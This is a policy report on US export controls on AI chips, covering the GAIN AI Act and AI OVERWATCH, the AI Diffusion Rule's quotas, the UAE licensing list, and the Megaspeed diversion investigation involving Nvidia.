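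Before applying, the seller had to announce the offer publicly and give American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for some or all of the chips. An American buyer who asked and took real steps toward a purchase within another 15 business days went ahead of the Chinese customer. The seller also had to certify that it was not giving foreign buyers better terms, that it had no backlog of American orders for the same chip or a comparable one, and that it could not reasonably foresee the export causing a backlog or reducing production capacity for Americans over the following 12 months. BIS had to refuse any application without this certification, and could still refuse one that had it.

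The public offer might have delayed a sale by six weeks, but the backlog condition could have blocked it altogether. An American order counted as backlog if the seller could not fill it within normal delivery times. Under a literal reading, a single Microsoft order that Nvidia could not fill on time could have stopped Nvidia from certifying a sale of comparable chips to anyone in China. In a shortage, Nvidia's largest customers would therefore have held something close to a veto over its Chinese business. The bill told BIS to write rules for requests made in bad faith, but those rules would not have covered genuine orders from companies that wanted more chips than they could get.

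The bill also closed the gap Nvidia had used for the H20, by covering any data center chip with a memory speed of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more, whatever its TPP. But the priority rules did not apply to chips that a company designs and makes exclusively for internal use, which would probably have exempted many of the chips Google and Amazon design for their own data centers.

### An exemption for trusted companies

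In 2025, American companies needed licenses even to equip their own data centers in some friendly countries, such as the United Arab Emirates. The bill would have lifted that requirement for trusted companies if the chips stayed under their ownership and control and did not go to a country of concern.

To qualify, a company had to protect its chips against diversion and submit to annual audits or attestations. It could not put more than half of its computing power abroad, and owners based in countries of concern could hold no more than 10 percent of the company. The large American cloud companies could probably have met these conditions easily. A foreign cloud company could not have qualified, however well it guarded its chips, because only Americans were eligible. The U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) contained much the same exemption, which resembled a scheme in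 the AI Diffusion Rule.

The proposal that Banks and Warren had submitted two months earlier did not include the exemption. That text, dated September 2 and printed in the Congressional Record as *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), would have required licenses for AI chips going almost anywhere outside a group of mostly allied countries, adding to the cloud companies' paperwork. It would also have made sellers publish the price and quantity of each planned sale, a requirement that the November bill dropped.

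Banks revised the proposal in October and said the changes did not change its intent but made it "stronger in a lot of ways", according to Bloomberg Government's *Senator Bucking Nvidia Opposition Tightens AI Chip Export Bill* (2025). Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that companies like Amazon and Microsoft welcomed changes to the bill.

### Buyers against seller

In mid-November, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Microsoft publicly supported the bill and that officials at Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff they did too, according to BusinessWorld's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, WSJ reports*. Anthropic also supported the bill, while Google and Meta had taken no position. Amazon had reason to be discreet, since it was asking Congress to restrict Nvidia while relying on it for scarce chips.

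investingLive (2025) puts Nvidia's lobbying spending for the year at $3.5 million by mid-November. American companies do not have to break down their lobbying costs by bill, so this figure probably covers other matters too. Even so, it is only about 0.02 percent of the $17 billion that Nvidia had earned in China in its previous financial year. Huang's access to the president may have been worth more than anything the company could buy with that money.

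Nvidia argued that the bill addressed a shortage that did not exist, because the company never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, agrees. It quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who said in July 2025 that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years. The commentary calls the bill protectionism because the bill would have rationed even older chips that China could otherwise buy.

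Supporters, by contrast, argued that chips were scarce. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Gizmodo and other outlets that because of the shortage, every advanced chip sold abroad was one the United States could not use. The group's *Letter to Congress Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* (2025) added that competition for scarce hardware made export controls less effective.

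If Nvidia was right that no American customers were waiting for chips, it could have signed the certification and lost little but time. Its claim that the bill would do great damage makes more sense if customers were waiting or soon would be. But Nvidia's objection to the 12-month forecast was fair, because demand for AI chips can change a great deal in a year, and a seller that guesses wrong might have to defend its certification to BIS.

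### How the bill fell out

In October 2025, the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act's priority rule as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defense policy. The vote was 77 to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Congress passes a defense bill every year, so lawmakers often attach measures to it that might fail on their own. The House version did not include the rule, so negotiators had to decide whether to keep it.

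David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, had been urging Senate Republicans to drop the GAIN AI Act since September. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) explains that the administration thought the bill would undercut a strategy of flooding world markets with American chips and conflict with recent deals to sell chips to China. In November the White House's congressional liaison office joined in, and officials called House leaders and asked them to oppose the bill.

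Huang met Trump and lawmakers in Washington in early December, and negotiators left the provision out. The Bloomberg report *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, carried by Transport Topics, calls the omission a win for Nvidia and a loss for Microsoft and Amazon. Huang called it "wise" and said the GAIN AI Act would have been even worse for the country than the AI Diffusion Rule, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*. Days later, Trump offered to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China.

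American buyers still got part of what they wanted. The BIS rule of January 2026 required exporters to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders, much as the bill would have. But it did not give American buyers a right of first refusal or include an exemption for trusted companies.

### AI OVERWATCH and the defense bill for 2027

After this defeat, lawmakers turned to stricter proposals. One was the SAFE Act, which would have written the existing limits on chip sales to China into law. The one that got furthest was the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Banks and Warren introduced in April 2026. It dropped the right of first refusal and gave Congress a role in reviewing licenses:

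| | GAIN, September 2025 | GAIN, November 2025 | AI OVERWATCH, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American buyers come first | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trusted American companies skip some licenses | No | Yes | Yes |
| BIS must refuse the strongest chips | No, but the text urges it to | No | Yes |
| Congress sees a license before approval | No | No | Yes, at least 30 days before |

The bill would ban sales to China of any data center chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more, the same limit as in the January rule. For chips first marketed after January 1, 2026, the limit would fall to 4,800, far below the H200's TPP. Nvidia slowed chips to just under earlier limits, but it could not sell China a new design slowed to just under the H200's level. The bill excludes chips not designed or marketed for data centers, so it would probably not stop sales of the workstation cards that Chinese companies have ordered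 by the million.

AI OVERWATCH would also cancel existing licenses for chips going to China, including those for the H200. BIS could not grant new ones until two weeks after the administration sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. In that strategy, the administration would have to determine whether China would slow its own chipmaking if it could buy American chips, which is the central question in Nvidia's case for selling there.

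*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that lawmakers added the bill to the fiscal 2027 defense bill in July, and that Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften it. This time Nvidia was in a weaker position. On December 3, senators questioned Huang, whom the company had rehired after his resignation in November, about the diversion of chips to China. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that day that Trump might have to bargain with Congress.

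Also on December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to let AI OVERWATCH and two other export control bills into the defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval they needed. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the House's final version of the defense bill includes all three and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. The article describes a ban of at least 18 months on chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, whereas the April bill set no end date. The defense bill would still need Trump's signature.

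### Self-interest or security?

Microsoft and Amazon supported a restriction that burdened their supplier, Nvidia, and Chinese competitors, and the November version also offered them an exemption. The exemption was probably worth more to them than priority over Chinese buyers, because it could have saved a cloud company a license application each time it expanded in a country such as the United Arab Emirates. Priority would hardly have eased a shortage, since Nvidia's H20 sales to China had fallen to less than a thousandth of its revenue by the autumn of 2025. It would have become more valuable if Washington allowed sales of better chips to China. But the roughly 880,000 that BIS had approved by May 2026 have only about 4 percent as much computing power as all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

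This explanation also fits Meta's silence, since Meta had no cloud business at the time. It fits Google's silence less well. Google makes its own chips, so it needed fewer of Nvidia's, but it has a large cloud business abroad and could have used the exemption.

The companies may also have believed that selling advanced chips to China was dangerous. The evidence for that motive is strongest for Anthropic. It called for strong chip controls in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), published in April, months before the fight over GAIN. It rents most of its chips, so an exemption for companies that own them would have helped it only indirectly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic left ITI, a technology trade group whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, because ITI opposed AI OVERWATCH and the two other bills. But Anthropic competes with Chinese AI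 developers, so it also has a commercial interest in keeping chips from them.

The bill's design seems to fit a commercial motive better than a security one. The GAIN AI Act would have let Nvidia apply to sell China a chip that American buyers had turned down, even though their refusal would not make the chip any less useful to China's military. But if security depends on how far the United States is ahead, moving a chip from a Chinese buyer to an American one helps by both adding to American computing power and limiting China's. The sponsors may also have chosen the priority rule for political reasons. Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) describes the bill's "America first" framing as designed to appeal to the Trump administration.

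Banks gave both reasons, saying that American technology should strengthen the country's "economy and security" before it went to adversaries (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Introduces GAIN AI Act*, 2025). The economist Bruce Yandle called alliances of this kind "bootleggers and Baptists", after the two groups that gained from bans on Sunday liquor sales. The Baptists made the moral case for the bans, from which the bootleggers profited. A senator worried about China's military and a cloud company short of chips can likewise support the same bill for different reasons.

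Records of what Microsoft and Amazon told Senate staff about the September text would help separate their motives. A company concerned mainly about security would probably have supported that text despite the extra licenses, while one that wanted the exemption would probably have waited for the revision. Their positions on AI OVERWATCH would also help, because that bill restricts exports to China more tightly but gives American buyers no right of first refusal. ITI's opposition is weak evidence, since a trade group's position can hide disagreement among its members and ITI was objecting to three bills at once.

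The cloud companies' response to limits on their own sales would be more revealing. The Remote Access Security Act, for example, would let the government restrict the rental of chips to Chinese customers through the cloud. Supporting it could cost Microsoft and Amazon revenue, whereas supporting the GAIN AI Act required them to give up almost nothing.

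## The AI Diffusion Rule and American clouds abroad

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS limited American cloud companies' expansion abroad by issuing the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the license requirement for advanced AI chips to the whole world. Close allies were largely exempt, and a few approved companies could build data centers in most other countries without asking permission each time. No government had relied more on a few companies to control where AI computing power goes. The companies most likely to be approved still opposed the rule, and the Trump administration dropped it two days before anyone had to comply.

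### Microsoft's agreement with G42

The rule had a precedent in a contract between Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). American officials were worried about G42's ties to Chinese companies, including Huawei. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, which agreed to remove Chinese equipment and run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board.

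The two companies also signed a binding assurance agreement, which they had worked out with the American and Emirati governments. It committed them to security standards and to checks on who used the technology. Smith told Reuters that if G42 broke its promises, Microsoft could impose financial penalties and take it to arbitration in London.

Microsoft still needed export licenses, because BIS had required them since 2023 for AI chips going to the UAE. In December 2024, Axios reported that the US government had approved chip exports to a data center Microsoft operated there, on the condition that Microsoft keep out people from countries under a US arms embargo.

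In Kraakman's terms, Microsoft was a chaperone, since it could watch G42 as a supplier, investor and board member. But it also had the conflict of interest that Tuch describes, because it was supposed to police a company in which it had just invested $1.5 billion.

### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sorted countries by the risk that chips sent there would be diverted or misused:

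| Group | Members | How a buyer could get advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | The United States and 18 others, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Without a license, after certifying that it would not pass them on |
| Middle group | Everyone else, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the UAE | Small orders without a license, larger ones within limits |
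| Embargoed countries | 24 countries, including China, Russia and Iran, plus Macau | Only with a license, which BIS would presume to deny |

A buyer in the middle group could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, or about 1,700 H100s. Larger orders needed a license, and BIS would count them against a countrywide limit of 790 million TPP from 2025 through 2027, or 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. BIS could double the limit for a country whose government promised to protect the chips.

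A company from the middle group could also apply for a "national" authorization, which set a separate limit for each company in each country. The limit rose from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 100,000 at the end of that year and 320,000 in 2027. BIS chose these numbers to keep such companies' clusters about 12 months behind those needed to train the most advanced models. The company's government also had to reach an arrangement with Washington.

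BIS said it applied the rule worldwide partly because Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries. The rule also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub. Otherwise, a company could have trained a model in the United States and exported its weights instead of the chips.

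### The universal authorization

Companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply for a "universal" authorization. A single approval would cover data centers everywhere outside the embargoed countries, and the country limits would be replaced by limits set as percentages of the company's own chips. With this authorization, Microsoft could have built data centers in Poland, India and Brazil without a separate license for each shipment.

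In return, the company accepted unusually detailed requirements from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It had to report its chips to BIS twice a year, site by site, and give 60 days' notice before moving any between countries. Outside assessors had to certify every year that its data centers met the security standards for the US government's most sensitive unclassified cloud systems. Server areas could not have windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock, unless the site had an intrusion alarm that brought a response within 15 minutes. Former employees of the Chinese government or military could not have unescorted access.

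The company also had to stop depending on Chinese suppliers for advanced chips and networking equipment. Without permission from BIS, it could not train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold outside the allied countries, or rent out chips for such training to a company from outside those countries. It could still rent out chips to run finished models.

Heim and colleagues had proposed that cloud providers act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers, and the authorization required them to play each role to some extent. It also gave BIS a punishment it could plausibly use. BIS could revoke Microsoft's status in one country, whereas revoking it worldwide would have hurt American interests abroad.

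### An example with a million chips

Suppose an American provider with this authorization owned one million H100-equivalents:

| Limit | Share of its computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum in the United States | 50% | 500,000 |
| Maximum outside the United States and the 18 allies | 25% | 250,000 |
| Maximum in any one country outside that group | 7% | 70,000 |

The provider would need at least four countries to use its full 250,000 chips, because three at 70,000 each would hold only 210,000. It could then put at most another 250,000 in allied countries. Once it had reached 7 percent in Malaysia, each further chip there would require about 13 more elsewhere (1 / 0.07 ≈ 14 in total). The percentages covered chips that the company, its parent and its subsidiaries owned, so chips it rented from others counted toward the owner's total.

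Only American companies had to keep a minimum share of their chips in their home country. A Japanese provider with a million chips would have had to keep 750,000 of them in the United States and allied countries, but not necessarily any in Japan.

The 70,000 chips are more than the 50,000 that a country's buyers without an authorization could together have licensed over three years, unless BIS raised the limit. Percentage limits also allow larger companies more chips. Google, with about five million H100-equivalents, could have put 350,000 in one country, while CoreWeave, with 850,000, could have put about 60,000 there.

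But the rule did not favor American companies in every respect. By 2027, an Emirati company with a national authorization could have owned 320,000 H100-equivalents in the UAE. An American company could have owned that many there only if it had 4.6 million worldwide. The American company's main advantages were that it could expand in many countries on one approval and, unlike the Emirati company, could apply without waiting for the host government to make a deal.

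### Why the companies objected

When BIS issued the rule, Microsoft said it was confident it could meet the security standards and still serve its customers. Six weeks later it asked the new administration to change the rule. In Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, Smith objected to putting important American partners in a second tier. According to GeekWire, his examples included Switzerland, Poland, Israel and the UAE. He was willing to keep the security standards but wanted the quantity limits removed, arguing that customers who doubted Microsoft could supply them might turn to China.

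The limits were far from constraining Microsoft in the UAE. In November 2025 the company said it had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there and licenses for another 60,400. Together these equal about 26,000 H100s, compared with the 70,000 allowed to a provider with only a million H100s worldwide. The more immediate risk was commercial, because a Polish bank choosing a cloud provider for the next decade might hesitate if American law limited how much that provider could build in Poland.

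Nvidia had a simpler reason to oppose the rule, since limiting foreign buyers also limited its sales. Its head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, called the rule a "regulatory morass" and complained that officials had drafted it in secret. The rule would also have steered foreign demand toward the hyperscalers. Nvidia had good reason to want other customers, because the hyperscalers get discounts from it and some design chips to replace Nvidia's.

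Oracle attacked the rule before BIS published it. Writing for the company, Glueck (2024) argued in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* that the proposal would cede most advanced AI projects abroad to China and endanger America's lead in cloud computing. Two weeks later, Glueck (2025) called it "highly complex and wildly overbroad" in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*. Oracle was expanding quickly in Malaysia, reportedly with ByteDance as a major customer, but it owned less computing power than the other hyperscalers. Under the rule, it would have needed about 1.4 million H100-equivalents worldwide to keep 100,000 in Malaysia. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) described the outcome in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* as regulatory capture by Microsoft and a loss for Oracle.

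All three companies warned that the rule would help China. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* makes a similar case. It notes that Malaysia was on track to become the world's third-largest data center country by 2026, and argues that such countries might support Chinese hardware and freely available Chinese models if they could not get enough American chips.

The argument about hardware is weak for the years that the country limits covered. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all would go to customers in China. A Malaysian company that had run out of American chips would probably have rented from an approved American cloud company or waited. The argument about models is stronger, because a country can adopt Chinese models without buying Chinese chips.

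### Dropped but not repealed

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Kharon. It promised a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026).

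The rule therefore stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, although BIS had told companies in a press release that they could ignore it. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, ruled on this arrangement in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury, the GAO found that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which BIS should have submitted to Congress. The GAO considered it too early to review the repeal because BIS had not yet carried it out.

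The gap mattered most for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Since November 2023, sellers had needed a license to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips went to a subsidiary in Malaysia. The AI Diffusion Rule rewrote that part of the regulations as a single worldwide license requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the new requirement, sellers could ask whether it still enforced the old one.

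On May 31, 2026, BIS said the old requirement still applied. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* says BIS issued the guidance in response to questions from industry, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) also treats it as clearing up an ambiguity. Quartz (2026) reported that a BIS spokesperson told reporters the requirements had "been in place since 2023".

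Nobody has published a count of the chips that Chinese subsidiaries bought in the meantime. The purchases may have included Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which BIS would not have licensed for China itself. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the guidance did not require data centers to stop using chips they already had, or suppliers to stop servicing those chips.

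If the requirement never lapsed, unlicensed sales during that year were illegal. BIS can impose civil fines without proving intent, and it rejected Applied Materials' reading of the law in a case with the maximum penalty. But a chip seller could cite BIS's own press release, which would make a large fine much harder to defend. In the model of a doubtful order, the seller might know who the buyer was and still assign a low value to q because it thought BIS had suspended the law.

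BIS removed most of the rule in November 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that it dropped the control on model weights but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule. The US government can therefore still extend licensing requirements to new countries without first establishing its authority over chips made in Taiwan.

### American operators in the Gulf

On the day BIS dropped the rule, Trump was in Riyadh. Nvidia announced there that it would sell 18,000 of its newest chips to Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, with several hundred thousand to follow over five years. Two days later, the United States and the UAE announced a five-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build it, and Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said American companies would operate the data centers. The first large project there, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt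 site for OpenAI and Oracle to run.

Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* had suggested that new chip restrictions could give the United States leverage in trade negotiations. The UAE deal worked much like that. In exchange for chips, the UAE promised to tighten its controls against diversion and to fund data centers in the United States at least as large as those it was getting. The second promise resembles the rule's requirement that American companies keep half their computing power at home, except that the UAE pays for the data centers.

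The rule's limits were looser than its critics implied. Reuters reported that a draft agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies. If each chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, the American share would equal a million H100s a year. The five hyperscalers owned the equivalent of about 14.2 million H100s at the end of 2025, and the rule would have let them place 7 percent of that, also about a million, in the UAE. One year of the planned imports would therefore have used up their combined limit. A second year's imports would have fit only if the companies had added the equivalent of another 14 million H100s worldwide, which is conceivable at their current rate of spending.

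The first approvals were much smaller than the plan. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. Each company's limit equals between 88,000 and 133,000 H100s, depending on the type of arithmetic used for the comparison. A national authorization would have allowed about 100,000 H100s by then.

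American companies also plan to run some of the chips in Saudi Arabia. Amazon and Humain announced plans for Amazon to manage up to 150,000 AI chips in Riyadh, and xAI agreed to use a 500-megawatt data center that Humain would build.

### From published standards to a list of names

In July 2026 BIS wrote part of the UAE arrangement into its regulations. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moves the country into a more favored group for exports in general. AI chips still need a license unless the recipient is on a special list, according to Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE*.

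The list, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026), names eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) and covers their subsidiaries. It also includes Emirati government agencies (but not state-owned companies) and two Emirati firms, G42 and its subsidiary Core42. To stay on the list, the two firms must either become American companies by April 6, 2027, or apply to BIS.

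| | Universal authorization, January 2025 | UAE list, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Companies from 19 countries that meet published standards | Named recipients; others may apply |
| Where it applies | Everywhere outside embargoed countries | The UAE |
| Limits on quantity | 50%, 25% and 7% of the company's computing power | None |
| Security duties | In the regulation | None in the list |
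| Reports to BIS | Chip counts by site, twice a year | None in the list |

The Gulf deals gave American operators most of the privileges they would have had under the Diffusion Rule, at least in the UAE. The operators can send chips to their own data centers there without individual licenses or the percentage limits that Microsoft had opposed. The GAIN AI Act would have given similar freedom to trusted American companies more widely. The November 2026 rule exempts many American companies from its new license requirements in five other countries.

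The deals have not visibly restored the duties. Contracts and intergovernmental agreements may require guards, audits and regular chip counts, just as Microsoft's agreement with G42 required checks on users. But few of these documents are public, so outsiders can't tell whether Oracle's duties in Abu Dhabi match Microsoft's or what happens if either company neglects them. If terms differ between contracts, BIS will also find it harder to compare reports, and a customer that one operator turns away may find another with looser obligations.

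American operators are still useful to BIS even without the old duties. The agency can question their executives and fine them at home, but it would need Emirati cooperation to do the same to G42. This is probably why BIS wants G42 and Core42 to become American. That would give Washington firmer legal authority over them, though it would not by itself make them less dependent on the UAE's government.

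The list also narrows the market, since it leaves out CoreWeave and all European and Japanese companies. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, CoreWeave or a company from any of the 18 allies, such as Japan or Germany, could have applied for the universal authorization by showing it met the same published standards as Microsoft. To join the UAE list, a company asks BIS for an opinion, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The regulation bases that decision on American national security and foreign policy interests, so a company that guards its chips well may still not know whether it will qualify.

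## Megaspeed and the duty to know the buyer's customers

BIS can deal individually with the eight American companies on the UAE list because there are so few. Across the rest of Asia, many of Nvidia's chips go to smaller cloud companies that BIS knows much less well. Server makers and resellers handle the chips before the cloud company rents them out, so a prohibited user may be three or four steps away from Nvidia.

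The number of buyers matters even if nearly all of them are honest. Suppose each of n cloud companies independently has a chance e of diverting chips in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

If e is 2 percent, the result is about 10 percent for five companies and 64 percent for fifty. The real risk is probably higher, because a prohibited buyer will look for the least careful company instead of picking one at random.

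### A customer that grew ninetyfold

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that became one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia within about two years. According to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), a Reuters report, the company was founded in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. Its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million. *The New York Times* reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products, and Bloomberg later put the figure at $4.6 billion. At $38,000 per chip including the server, those sums would buy about 50,000 to 120,000 chips.

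Megaspeed's accounts don't make clear who paid for its orders. It spent less than $1 million in cash on investments in 2024, and had raised only $10 million in financing the year before. Suppliers may have given it credit, customers may have paid in advance, or it may have leased equipment. All of these are legal, but a careful seller would have wanted to know who was funding the orders.

It was also hard to tell who ran the company. Reuters found only two listed officers, both Singapore citizens, and a Singapore parent company, Swiftdata, set up in October 2023. Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, had reportedly stepped down as managing director that November. Yet American and Singaporean officials describe her as chief executive in June 2025, and Singapore's government calls her one of Megaspeed's key controllers. A seller that relied on the company register could easily have missed her.

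### Two investigations

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 for possible export violations. The Commerce and Justice Departments say investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

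Singapore had opened its own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) states that Singapore first learned of the American interest in Megaspeed on June 24, the day of the BIS inspection. By then the two governments, though friendly, had been investigating the same company separately for four months.

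The servers had passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere. Declarations made in Singapore could not show this, so the police requested records from abroad, including from Supermicro, the American server maker. According to the ministry, Supermicro provided "limited cooperation", and repeated requests to American authorities for help with the company produced little. The ministry gives no reason. One possible reason is the problem Arlen identified, that a firm's records can become evidence against it.

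In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Alice Huang had committed an offense over the declarations. They also judged that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

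The central allegation is that Megaspeed smuggled Nvidia chips into China. Neither country had charged the company by late November 2026. Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) reports that Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was no evidence of such exports. In November 2026, Megaspeed promised to cooperate with the US government and said it had hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips. Nvidia said in October 2025 that its own inquiry had given it no reason to believe anyone had diverted the chips.

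Nvidia had by then stopped selling to Megaspeed, which is consistent with that statement, since a seller can drop a customer it only has doubts about. Stopping also cost Nvidia little, because even $4.6 billion of purchases over two or three years would be only 1 or 2 percent of its revenue. The timing suggests that Nvidia acted because investigators had asked for its records rather than because it had found a problem through its own checks.

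BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List on November 23, 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's decision. The rule, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), also covers Swiftdata and five other companies. It cites a "significant risk" that they are or will become involved in diversion, but does not find that any diversion took place. Bonifacic (2026) points out in *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* that the listing binds every American seller. BIS will refuse licenses by default. Before the listing, Nvidia's private list bound only Nvidia, so a server maker with chips in stock could still have supplied Megaspeed unless Nvidia or the server maker's own lawyers objected.

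### Jensen Huang's resignation and return

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's AI chips. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Megaspeed denied wrongdoing, and Nvidia said it had found no evidence that chips were diverted. The case raises the question of how much a chip seller should have to know about its buyers' customers.

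Nvidia's contact with the investigators is more directly relevant to export controls. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the Commerce agents investigating Megaspeed in August 2025. Teter wrote that Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined to meet and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to handle the case by the book, according to a Commerce official. Some officials thought the contact broke procedure and could taint the case, and the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work.

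The departments' joint statement does not mention the emails and presents the change of lead as the next step after the June inspection. Both accounts could be true. A company whose records are evidence has ordinary reasons to talk to investigators, but few could cite the agency head's permission when they do.

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on November 23, the same day that BIS listed Megaspeed. Nvidia said that senior US officials had provided input and that the board was confident his return posed no national security risk. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that President Trump, citing the attorney general, said officials had nothing to show that Huang had broken the law. Trump also urged Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of export compliance.

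Nolan (2026) reports in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* that Nvidia's shares rose by about a third that day and helped lift the S&P 500 by 5 percent. An administration that wanted to bar Nvidia from exporting would have to expect the market to fall, which makes such a threat even harder to believe.

The board is keeping some of the changes it made during the crisis. A committee of independent directors will oversee export compliance, and Nvidia is looking for its first chief compliance officer. These changes could make it harder for a sales team to override doubts about a customer. But Nvidia will not learn much about a cloud company's own customers unless it also starts asking for that information.

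### What sellers check

An American prosecution shows how a seller can check a buyer and still miss diversion. In March 2026 the Justice Department announced charges against three people linked to Supermicro, including co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, but not against the company itself. The indictment alleges that they conspired to send servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China through a company in Southeast Asia, which had bought about $2.5 billion of servers since 2024. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks in spring 2025.

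Supermicro had collected documents about who would use the servers, and its compliance staff had arranged inspections of the buyer's equipment. According to the indictment, the defendants deceived the compliance staff at both stages. Two of the three defendants worked for Supermicro, so the alleged deception came partly from inside the company doing the checks. A stricter questionnaire would have done little to prevent this, but an inspector who did not answer to the sales staff and could match each server to its serial number would have had a better chance.

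Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but it prosecutes people for lying to suppliers, and it has brought a similar case on that basis. In February 2025, police charged three men with fraud by false representation over server purchases. Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) reported charges against four companies and a fourth person, who was charged in April, and said police had seized or frozen more than S$56 million of assets. By the time of Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged* (2026), five people and six companies had been charged. Reuters describes the case as unrelated to Megaspeed.

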